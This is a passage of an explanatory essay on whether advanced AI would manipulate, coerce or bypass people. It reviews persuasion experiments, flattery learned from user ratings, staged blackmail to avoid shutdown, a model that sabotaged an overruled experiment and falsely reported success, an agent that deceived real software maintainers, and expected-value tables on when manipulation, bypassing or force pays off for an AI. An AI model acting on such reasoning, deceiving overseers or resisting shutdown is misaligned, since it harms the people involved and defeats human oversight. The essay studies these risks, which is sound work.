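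It would be a mistake to fill these gaps by extrapolating from the existing results, because the known advantage comes mostly from volume, and people can read only so fast. To be much more persuasive, a more intelligent system would need some other advantage, such as better judgement about what to say to whom. The speed limit that Hackenburg and colleagues imposed offers a way to look for this. A model that beat coached debaters with messages as short and slow as theirs would have to be choosing its words better than they do. The models in their experiment only matched the debaters, but the experiments ended in May 2026, and AI companies have released stronger models since.

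## Whether AI systems manipulate people without being told to

In nearly all the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade. Those experiments measure capability, meaning what a system can do when it tries, rather than propensity, meaning what it tends to do unasked. A very persuasive system may rarely try to persuade anyone unless told to, and a clumsy chatbot may still flatter everyone who talks to it.

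A system might manipulate someone because a person told it to, because its training accidentally rewarded manipulation, or because it worked out that manipulation would help it finish a task. If a system manipulates people when told to, that shows it is willing to obey but is little evidence of whether it would do so unprompted. The other two causes can overlap, since training also shapes which methods a system considers.

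### What Anthropic told its model to do

In a study of 50 analysts, Anthropic instructed Claude to favor randomly assigned options, and the analysts followed Claude's preferences 86 percent of the time. But Anthropic did not instruct Claude to mislead anyone. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the study as a test of whether experts still make the important decisions when they hand their work to an AI. According to the full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, both options were defensible in every decision, and Claude "made the best honest case" for its assigned option. According to Cornelißen's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the hidden instructions also told Claude not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its side.

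Claude influenced the analysts by arguing for only one option. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other, and the analysts often didn't ask. In 77 percent of the decisions, Claude gave its view before the analyst had taken a position.

The coin flip for the final recommendation, whether to expand or close the advisory service, had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. But Herdağdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82 percent of the recommendations from just the coin flips for the four earlier choices, such as how to measure a farm's productivity, compared with 61 percent by always guessing the more common recommendation.

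This was probably manipulation under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, because the analysts didn't know that Claude had been assigned a side. It probably wasn't under Noggle's definition, because Claude offered sound reasons for a reasonable choice.

Claude also has preferences that nobody assigned. In a comparison that Cornelißen describes, Claude chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs without being told to take a side. A stable preference could influence thousands of analysts if they consult the same model, even though it isn't an attempt to influence anyone. Wright quotes the researchers' warning that an apparent consensus among experts might then reflect the model's assumptions.

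The study is evidence that a misaligned superintelligence doing an expert's work could steer the result without lying, but it provides no evidence that such a system would be inclined to.

### How rewarding approval can produce manipulation

Developers often train chatbots on feedback. People, or programs standing in for them, approve some of the chatbot's replies and reject others, and the developer adjusts the model to make the approved kind more likely. The procedure doesn't record why someone approved a reply. If some users are more likely to approve replies that flatter or mislead them, training will make the chatbot more likely to flatter and deceive those users, even if no one intended it.

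Suppose that a chatbot advises 100 people on their business plans. Ninety are careful and ten are susceptible to flattery. They approve of its replies at these rates:

| Users | Approve an honest reply | Approve a flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 90 careful users | 80% | 40% |
| 10 susceptible users | 50% | 90% |

If the chatbot is honest with everyone, it gets 72 approvals from the careful users and 5 from the susceptible ones, or 77 in total. If it flatters everyone, it gets 36 from the careful users and 9 from the susceptible ones, or 45 in total. Honesty is therefore the better policy for a chatbot that can't tell the two groups apart. If it can, it gets 72 + 9 = 81 approvals by flattering the susceptible users and being honest with the careful ones.

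The chatbot can gain approvals by flattering the users it judges susceptible, even if it misjudges some of them. Flattery gains an average of 0.4 approvals from a susceptible user and loses an average of 0.4 from a careful one, so it raises the expected total whenever the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. If the chatbot classifies each user correctly 80 percent of the time, it picks out an average of 8 susceptible users and 18 careful ones, and flattering all 26 lowers its total from 77 to 73. At 95 percent accuracy, it picks out an average of 9.5 susceptible users and 4.5 careful ones, and flattering them raises the total from 77 to 79.

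The chatbot is rewarded in the same way in both cases. Flattery starts to earn reward only because the chatbot has become better at reading people, so an improvement in capability can create a new tendency.

Making susceptible users rarer hides the problem without removing it. If only 2 in every 100 users are susceptible, a chatbot that identifies them perfectly gains 0.8 approvals per 100 users by flattering them, and a developer watching the overall approval rate might not notice. But in conversations with those two users, the chatbot still gets approval 90 percent of the time with flattery, compared with 50 percent without it.

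### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this process with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their tests. Other language models played the users and gave it a thumbs up or down. The researchers retrained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations, and repeated the cycle.

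Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, the model learned to give it. In another setting, the model's ticket-booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, such as by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

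When only 2 percent of the users in a therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and behave properly with the rest. It recognised these users from hints about their character in the conversation, and still targeted them when the researchers removed explicit statements that they were gullible.

Two attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up to three quarters of the training data, but the model then scored better on standard safety tests. Using a second AI to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

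The researchers also let the model write out its reasoning privately before it replied. It almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, even in situations designed to make that difficult, and it often expressed a willingness to deceive people for their own benefit. This is weak evidence about its purpose, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. But it suggests that a system trained in this way might not describe its behavior as manipulation, even in its private reasoning.

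Training produced the manipulation in these experiments by accident, in the sense that the researchers rewarded approval and never asked for deceit. But they wrote the rules for how simulated users gave approval, so the experiments show what training does if some people reward harmful replies, but can't show how many real people do.

The same mechanism could affect a superintelligence if its developers trained it on human approval, and greater skill at reading people would make the problem worse. But Llama learned tricks that worked within one or two messages. When Williams and colleagues tried to train over up to ten steps, the training was too unstable to produce a significant increase in harm. A months-long campaign like the one at the power station would require much more than these short-term tricks.

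### Flattery in chatbots that people use

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. Because of those other changes, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, but it is what one would expect from the numerical example. Users noticed the flattery because the model flattered nearly everyone, and it would have been harder to detect if the model had flattered only 2 percent of them.

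Anthropic and researchers at the University of Toronto analysed more than 1.5 million anonymised conversations with Claude. According to Tech Digest, about one in 1,300 showed signs that Claude had distorted the user's view of reality, and about one in 6,000 suggested that it had nudged the user into acting against their own values.

The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that the affected users at first rated these conversations positively. Training a model on those ratings would reward the distortion. But the study doesn't establish that approval training caused the problem. Some people ask a chatbot to make their decisions for them, and a model may comply simply because it follows instructions.

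Sabour and colleagues found a similar problem with ratings in an experiment where researchers told AI assistants to steer people towards bad choices. In the scenarios about emotional problems, 86.5 percent of people called one of the two manipulative assistants helpful, compared with 87.2 percent for the neutral one, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Because the assistants were told to manipulate people, the experiment is not evidence that AI systems tend to do so on their own. But it does suggest that positive ratings are a very poor guide to whether advice is good.

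Telling users to be careful may not solve this. Requarth (2026) reports in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* that warnings about biased AI don't make people better at avoiding its effects. Developers would do better to rely on feedback given after users learn how things turned out, but this feedback is slow to collect, and many outcomes never become clear.

### Blackmail in staged scenarios

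In 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI models would harm the organisations they worked for when something threatened their goals. In the best-known scenario, a model managed a fictional company's emails and learned from them that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages of an Anthropic report that describe models from every major developer tested as showing at least some willingness to do harm without being told to, including blackmail and corporate espionage. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

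Blackmail is coercion rather than manipulation, but the tests are relevant because a system that uses a person's secret as leverage might also use their loneliness or ambition.

Critics objected that the scenarios forced the models' choice. The researchers had supplied both the threat of replacement and the secret that could be used for blackmail, and had removed most of the ordinary alternatives. Anthropic acknowledged that this left the models few options between failure and harm. That is a good reason not to treat the rates of blackmail as forecasts, but it doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because a model could always do nothing and let the company replace it.

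Anthropic's later research supports a related criticism, that the models were acting out a story. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Claude 4 had treated the prompt as the opening of a drama and behaved as AIs do in the fiction it had learned from. Its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, with almost nothing about acting independently in a job. The model misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

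So the blackmail has two of the three origins. Within the scenario, the model used a threat to try to avoid shutdown, but its readiness to do so was probably an accident of training. This explanation is only partly comforting, because a model acting out a story can still send a real email. But it does weaken the argument that any sufficiently intelligent system would arrive at blackmail by reasoning alone.

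Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on this test, never blackmailing anyone, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. The earliest of these results call for some caution because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

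The way developers correct a model therefore matters. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave, and its rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on a set of test-like examples 28 times as large. Because these conversations were unlike the tests, the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations.

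### What newer models do in other scenarios

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for different failures in newer models. In one scenario, which they ran 20 times with each of 12 models, the model was an AI company's research assistant whose objection to an experiment had been overruled. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. In the run they describe most fully, it reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would just restart it. It disabled the experiment instead and reported that the job had completed successfully. It admitted this when the project leader asked direct questions.

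Gemini deceived the team to achieve another goal. But the researchers had written in the scenario's files that Gemini objected to the experiment, so they supplied the motive as well as the opportunity. They had also adjusted the scenario while testing it on Gemini, which makes comparisons with other models unfair. Only one of the other 11 models acted covertly, in a single run, though most sometimes interfered openly and told the team.

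In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that the situation might be a test. A model might behave worse in a test because nothing seems to be at stake, or better because someone seems to be watching, so staged scenarios can overstate or understate how badly it would behave in real use.

Lynch and colleagues also mention another case of coercion, which happened outside any test and targeted a real person. An autonomous AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software package, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

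### The agent that tried to deceive a software maintainer

In July 2026, AISI gave AI agents a security exercise in a simulated computer network. A typical task in such an exercise is to find protected information. The agents had access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous requests.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent, running Anthropic's model Mythos 5, that tried to reach its target through a real software project that had no part in the exercise. The agent wrote malicious code and submitted it to the project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent other people messages and files meant to get them,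 or their AI tools, to run malicious code.

AISI had asked the agent to solve the exercise. It had not told the agent to deceive anyone, but had not told it to leave outsiders alone either. The agent chose the target, the false identities and the lies itself.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old, noticed that the code was malicious and warned the maintainer, and the agent used a false account to try to discredit him, according to SC Media (2026). The maintainer refused the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in its searches.

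This is the clearest case of manipulation chosen as a means to a goal, though several facts limit what it can prove. A security exercise encourages a system to think like an attacker, and human attackers routinely deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but that can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules when they had what they needed to succeed within them. AISI doesn't know whether the agent understood that the people were real. OpenAI, whose model GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI found, told The Guardian that the conditions did "not reflect ordinary use", according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026).

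Such behaviour was also uncommon. AISI ran the exercise 122 times across seven models and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5. Not all of the actions were attempts to influence people, and most came from one agent's sustained effort.

Even so, the incident bears more directly on a superintelligence than the other cases do. Manipulation that comes from approval training might disappear with a better reward, and a system that manipulates people because of its instructions can be given different ones. The agent in AISI's exercise needed no reward for pleasing the maintainer and had no apparent interest in him. It tried to deceive him because it had decided that it needed the code approved, and he could approve it.

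## When an AI would need people and when it could do without them

If the agent in AISI's security exercise had been able to add its code to the project directly, it would not have needed the maintainer. Manipulation is only one way to get something that people control. A system could also offer them an honest deal, use force or threats, or bypass them. Which method it would choose depends on why it is seeking what they control and on the drawbacks of each method.

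### Why many goals call for resources

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the standard argument that an AI would want resources whatever its purpose. He claims that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, even one as pointless as counting the grains of sand on an island. But some things would help an agent achieve nearly any goal, so he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them (instrumental convergence). He lists five:

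- staying in operation
- keeping its present goals
- becoming more intelligent
- improving its technology
- acquiring resources, such as matter and energy

A system that counts grains of sand can't finish if someone switches it off, and with more computers it could count faster and check its results. Even a modest goal might call for unlimited resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and keep checking forever. This assumes that the agent always prefers a slightly higher chance of success and has no competing goal, whereas an agent that needed only 99 percent certainty would stop checking when it reached that level.

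Bostrom also accepts that gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to do it, or for one that faces rivals as powerful as itself. Other philosophers dispute particular items on the list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, for example, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

### Would an AI actually pursue power?

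In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a superintelligence that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

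Gallow then asks what a superintelligence would do if its desires were chosen at random from all possible desires. He finds that it would be somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival or resources, and concludes that these findings at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

But the bias towards having more choices can be strong. Suppose that an AI can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will keep running nine times in ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally in 2021 that, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown.

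Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies with an invented place called Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave, but it can move among many harmless states, such as counting sheep. If shutting down led to 90 such states instead of one outcome, then by the reasoning in the example, the AI would shut down in 90 cases out of 99. Turner and colleagues could accept this, but then developers could remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. Turner and colleagues could instead say that a sensible agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much the same, but then counting outcomes is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

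Thorstad also argues that an AI might seek some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks AI systems trained on a huge range of human writing are likely to pick up similar scruples. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

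That refusal is weak evidence, because a model's answers in a chat may not predict how it acts independently. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback could pass standard safety tests and still manipulate susceptible users. But Thorstad is right that developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, so a result about random goals can't by itself show what goals a real system will have.

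Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the argument. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of results, and proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position with clearly more power. But many positions can't be ranked, such as having a veto or a boost over ten possible outcomes. The veto would let the agent rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. The boost would let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12 and leave the others at 1/12 each.

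- An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the veto, which is certain to prevent it. With the boost, it would still face that outcome one time in 12.
- An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance. With the veto, it would have only 1 in 9.

Predicting which position an agent would choose requires knowing something about its goals. This knowledge is mostly unnecessary when absolute power is within reach, because an agent that can bring about any outcome it likes has no use for anything less. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to be most useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI with a good chance of near-total control, and relatively uninformative about an AI with many rivals.

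He also notes that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept anyone's suggestion, all of them have complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when they want different things and won't give way.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid assuming how likely each goal is. It treats people's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI, whatever the AI's goal. But it concedes that predicting behaviour requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction.

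### Comparing the options with invented numbers

An invented example shows how much the sizes matter. Suppose the system at the power station values a new power line at 100 and chooses the option with the highest expected value, meaning the average result over many repetitions.

| Option | Chance of success | Gain from success | Costs and risks | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulate the operators | 0.5 | 100 | Costs 1, with a 0.3 chance of losing 50 if they find out | 50 − 1 − 15 = 34 |
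| Offer an honest deal | 0.6 | 50, because the system concedes half | None | 30 |
| Bypass the operators | 0.1 | 100 | Costs 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Use force | 0.2 | 100 | Costs 10, with a 0.8 chance of losing 50 | 20 − 10 − 40 = −30 |

Manipulation is worth slightly more than honesty. If the operators get better at detecting manipulation and the chance of discovery rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the value of manipulation falls to 50 − 1 − 30 = 19 and the honest deal becomes the best option. This switch happens once the chance of discovery passes 0.38.

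The risk of detection deters manipulation only if the operators can penalize the system. The loss of 50 represents that penalty, such as cutting off the system's power or replacing it. If they could do nothing, manipulation would be worth 49 even if they were certain to find out. A system would therefore have the most to gain from manipulation while it still needed people's work but they could no longer punish it.

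Now suppose better robots raise the chance of bypassing people successfully from 0.1 to 0.95. Bypassing is then worth 95 − 5 = 90, far more than any other option in the table. It would be worth more than manipulation at any chance of success above 0.39.

The same numbers help to assess Thorstad's point about robbing banks. Mild scruples can change the system's choice when the options are close in value. If a mild dislike of deceiving people lowered the value of manipulation by 5, manipulation would be worth 29 and the system would prefer the honest deal. But if the system could do without people, and bypassing them were worth 90, it would need a very strong dislike of doing so, equivalent to more than 60, to choose the deal instead.

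A system might also manipulate people in order to become independent of them. In the example, being able to bypass people reliably raises the value of its best option from 34 to 90, so becoming independent is worth up to 56 to it. Instead of asking the manager for a power line, it might persuade him to buy repair robots. The table leaves out such combinations, and real systems would have to guess the probabilities. The table's 0.5 chance of successful manipulation doesn't come from the persuasion experiments, none of which tested a request like the one in the example.

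### What AI still needs from people

A self-sufficient AI is one that could keep itself running and growing with no human work. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, proposed testing for this by asking whether AI systems could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Today's systems would fail, because they depend on people for at least four things:

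- chips, for which people mine very pure quartz, make silicon wafers from it and etch circuits onto them
- power, for which people build and run generating plants and transmission lines
- repairs, since machines and buildings wear out
- permission, since people own the land and equipment and can switch the machines off

Permission differs from the other three because a robot could replace someone who repairs power lines but can't give consent on an owner's behalf. Cotra's test doesn't cover permission, since nobody would be left to refuse it. An AI could therefore pass the test and still have a reason to manipulate, threaten or bargain with living people who could obstruct it.

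Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. When the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he put the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never happen. Both are informed judgements, but neither comes from a detailed model of what the AI industry needs.

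They disagree mainly about robots. Lee thinks robots are far from matching the human hand, which can sense how hard it is gripping something. He also doubts that robots will soon be cheap and durable enough. A human body can work for decades, but a robot is of little use if its elbow motor wears out in a week. Six years before the debate, he wrote about small robots that deliver lunches along pavements. They already worked well and he expected them to spread quickly, but he still doesn't see them everywhere.

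Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls the robots, which is improving quickly. She puts production of humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands a year. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, factories would make about 10 million robots in the tenth year after that, bringing the total to about 20 million. How many would be working then depends heavily on Lee's point about durability. There would be about 10 million if each robot lasted a year, but only about 200,000 if each lasted a week.

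Lee's other argument concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this work because it's profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks superintelligent systems might invent tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves, and not need humanoid robots. Lee accepts that this is possible but thinks it could take decades.

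Self-sufficiency also won't arrive all at once. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems going takes tens of millions of people, and she would like researchers to track how that number falls. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI might keep going with only people it had coerced or who had willingly joined it. Lee doubts the number will fall that far while AI still needs anyone. Even if a robot can do 99 percent of a job at a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do the rest, and there are many such places. But he agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society of human workers, with cameras on their heads and instructions in their ears, a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

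Persuasion may become more useful to an AI as it depends on fewer people, because persuading a few thousand people is easier than persuading tens of millions. Once it needs nobody's work, it has to persuade only those who could obstruct it.

Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a milestone because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself. But she warns that the danger could begin earlier. AI systems might take control of the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks, or might manipulate people into building what the systems need to become self-sufficient.

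### The treacherous turn

An AI that cooperates because it needs people has a reason to stop cooperating when it no longer needs them. Bostrom illustrated this in 2012 with an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Its makers might arrange things so that it could calculate the most digits by helping people. If it later expected to calculate more by destroying humanity, its behaviour would at once take a "sinister turn". In his 2014 book, he called such a change a treacherous turn.

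The system's goal and its way of choosing stay the same throughout. In the invented example, a system that faces good detection offers the operators an honest deal worth 30. When its chance of bypassing them rises to 0.95, it abandons the deal based on the same calculation. Better detection makes the system honest for as long as it needs the operators, but gives it no reason to stay honest afterwards unless it could still gain by trading with them.

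A long record of good behaviour is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Suppose people think there is a 50 percent chance that a system is on their side and will always behave well. Otherwise, it is waiting for a chance to act against them, and each month it has a 1 percent risk of giving itself away. A deceptive system would still have about a 55 percent chance of keeping a clean record for five years, so such a record should raise people's confidence only from 50 percent to about 65 percent.

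The system could also switch from manipulating people to bypassing them too early. With the original numbers, it would switch once its chance of success passed 0.39, when it would still be more likely to fail than to succeed. A failed attempt would warn everyone. If people responded to failure by imposing a loss of 50 on the system, it would do better to wait until its chance reached about 0.6. The threat of punishment would therefore delay the switch but make it more likely to succeed.

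The argument applies only to an AI that cooperates purely as a means to something else. An AI that cared about people for their own sake would have no reason to turn on them. Both kinds may act the same way while they depend on people, which would make them hard to tell apart.

### Taking power with and without persuasion

Linch argues that superhuman manipulation is a key ability in many of the earliest and most likely ways AI could take over. This makes sense for an AI that has no robots or property, since it can affect the physical world only through people or machines they control. But in a note to the essay, written after new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, Linch says superhuman persuasion now seems somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research.

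If automated research came first, an AI might gain great technical ability before it became an exceptional persuader. It could then find ways to bypass people, although it could also use its research skills to become more persuasive. It would still have to deal with staff at the company running it, but they already want its help and give it access to their computers, so ordinary persuasion might be enough.

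An AI could also get what people control without their agreement by breaking into computers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. An AI that breaks into a computer still needs someone to supply the electricity and replace broken parts. An owner who notices the intrusion can also disconnect the machine, so the AI may need to deceive people about what it is doing.

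AI systems might also overpower people by sheer numbers. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, that they wouldn't have to be more intelligent than people to do this. Training an advanced model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, he calculates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's workforce. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

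Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AI copies want to defeat humanity and will cooperate to do it. Even then, people could switch off the data centres if they found out early enough. He therefore expects the copies to behave well most of the time while their numbers grow, and to look for a safe place to run their own servers. They might get one by recruiting human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later. The allies could rent buildings in their own names so that the authorities saw nothing unusual.

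Even an AI that relied on running many copies of itself would probably need some people at first. Hundreds of millions of copies could write software or trade shares, but they could not replace a transformer at a power station without a robot or a willing engineer. However, they would need to win over far fewer people than a system that had to persuade the public, and they could approach millions of candidates at once.

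People might also hand over control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people earn that money by doing work that someone needs. In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy.

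If AI does the work more cheaply, this arrangement could come apart in several steps:

1. Companies replace workers with AI, because those that don't lose business to competitors.
2. Wages fall as a share of income, so businesses have less reason to make what workers want.
3. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI companies and less from workers, so they have less reason to listen to citizens.
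4. Companies that profit from AI use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to stop.

At first, people might grow richer while losing influence over how the economy uses its resources. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities that AI systems also compete for. They argue that making each AI system obey its owner wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the owners would face the same competitive pressure.

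This account's starting point is easier to believe than a sudden takeover because it doesn't require treachery or superhuman persuasion. Its later steps are less certain. People would still have votes and property when their work lost its value, and they could use both to demand a share of the wealth. The forecast depends on those protections failing in many countries and never recovering. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises such forecasts, notes that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

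At the power station, this process might begin when the company stops replacing operators who retire, because the system can do their jobs. Each decision saves money, and the system may have given honest advice about all of them. After 20 years, the last manager still has the right to refuse a new power line, but he no longer has staff who could run the station without the system.

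## Whether an indifferent AI would leave people unharmed

A system that no longer needs the power station's staff has no reason to manipulate them into working for it. Svedic thought that such a system would leave people in peace. His essay named two main causes of conflict between species: competition for resources, and behaviour that is irrational because it harms a species' own long-term survival. He expected a superintelligence to avoid both. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

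1. Two parties have a reason to fight only over something that both want, that is scarce, and that is worth more than the fight would cost.
2. A superintelligence would want little of what people live on. It doesn't eat, and mild weather is no use to it.
3. Where its wants overlap with theirs, as with metal and energy, it could find plenty in places where nobody would resist.
4. It would be too rational to fight out of hatred or pride.

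An AI doesn't have to be kind to leave people unharmed, as long as peace takes less effort than conflict. World of Weird Things illustrated the idea with people who build rocket launch pads. They may destroy a beehive or two, but they bear the bees no ill will and destroy no more hives than they have to.

### Withdrawing from the world

In a version of the argument that World of Weird Things put forward in 2025, the AI retreats into a virtual universe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page of the online supplement to their book, that any digital realm depends on physical equipment. People evolved above ground and have no special interest in what lies a hundred metres below it, but they dig enormous pits to get metal because it is useful for many other things. Likewise, an AI would need chips, electricity and cooling to run a virtual universe,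 and more of them to run a more detailed one.

Even an AI that needed only a single data centre to achieve its goals couldn't ignore people, because it would have to stop them from switching the data centre off.

In another version, the AI leaves for space, which has strong sunlight, no weather, and metal in the asteroids. That wouldn't necessarily protect Earth, because the AI could use both. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people destroy chimpanzees' habitat although they have plenty of space elsewhere. People want the land and wood, and can take them without giving up the territory they already have.

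Earth's gravity would only slightly discourage an AI from moving material off the planet. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes a minimum of about 17 kilowatt-hours, which would cost less than two dollars at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Rockets cost far more, but a superintelligence might find a cheaper way.

Both versions also leave out the AI's makers. If a company spent billions on a system and it then fell silent or flew away, the company would probably change the training and build another. People would then have to live with the AI's successors.

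### Rivers and anthills

People don't lie to rivers or bargain with them, because neither would have any effect. But they dam rivers, divert them and pour waste into them, all without hostility. They are indifferent in the sense that they never ask what would be good for the river, though they may study it closely. Engineers measure a river's flow for years before they build a dam.

The physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with ants is closer than the comparison with a river, because ants have a welfare that can be damaged. In an online question session in October 2015, summarised in the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015), he said, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who probably doesn't hate ants but will flood any anthill in the valley. The ants drown even though the engineers have no need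 to manipulate them.

The comparison is imperfect because people, unlike ants, can understand the plans for the dam, object to them and sabotage the machinery. These abilities give people a better chance of protecting themselves, but they also give an AI a reason to deal with people that the engineers don't have with ants.

An indifferent AI would leave people unharmed if it met four conditions:

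- It doesn't depend on people.
- It doesn't fear them.
- It doesn't want what they live on.
- It doesn't damage their surroundings by its own activity.

As an AI grows stronger, some of these conditions become easier to meet and others harder. A new AI still needs people and has reason to fear them. A much stronger AI may no longer need or fear people, but if it got its strength by building mines, factories and power plants, it will take more from the world around it and do more damage. Harmless indifference is therefore most likely from an AI that becomes powerful while staying small, or one that moves far away and has no use for Earth.

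### Would it fear people?

People couldn't beat a superintelligence in a fight, but having built one, they might build another with different goals that could. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that this gives an AI a reason to kill people even if it has no use for anything they own. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than protecting everything the AI has against whatever they might build next.

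He also considers a milder policy, in which the AI watches people and stops anyone who starts work on a rival. He rejects it because people are clever and would try to get around the monitoring, a risk the AI could eliminate by killing them.

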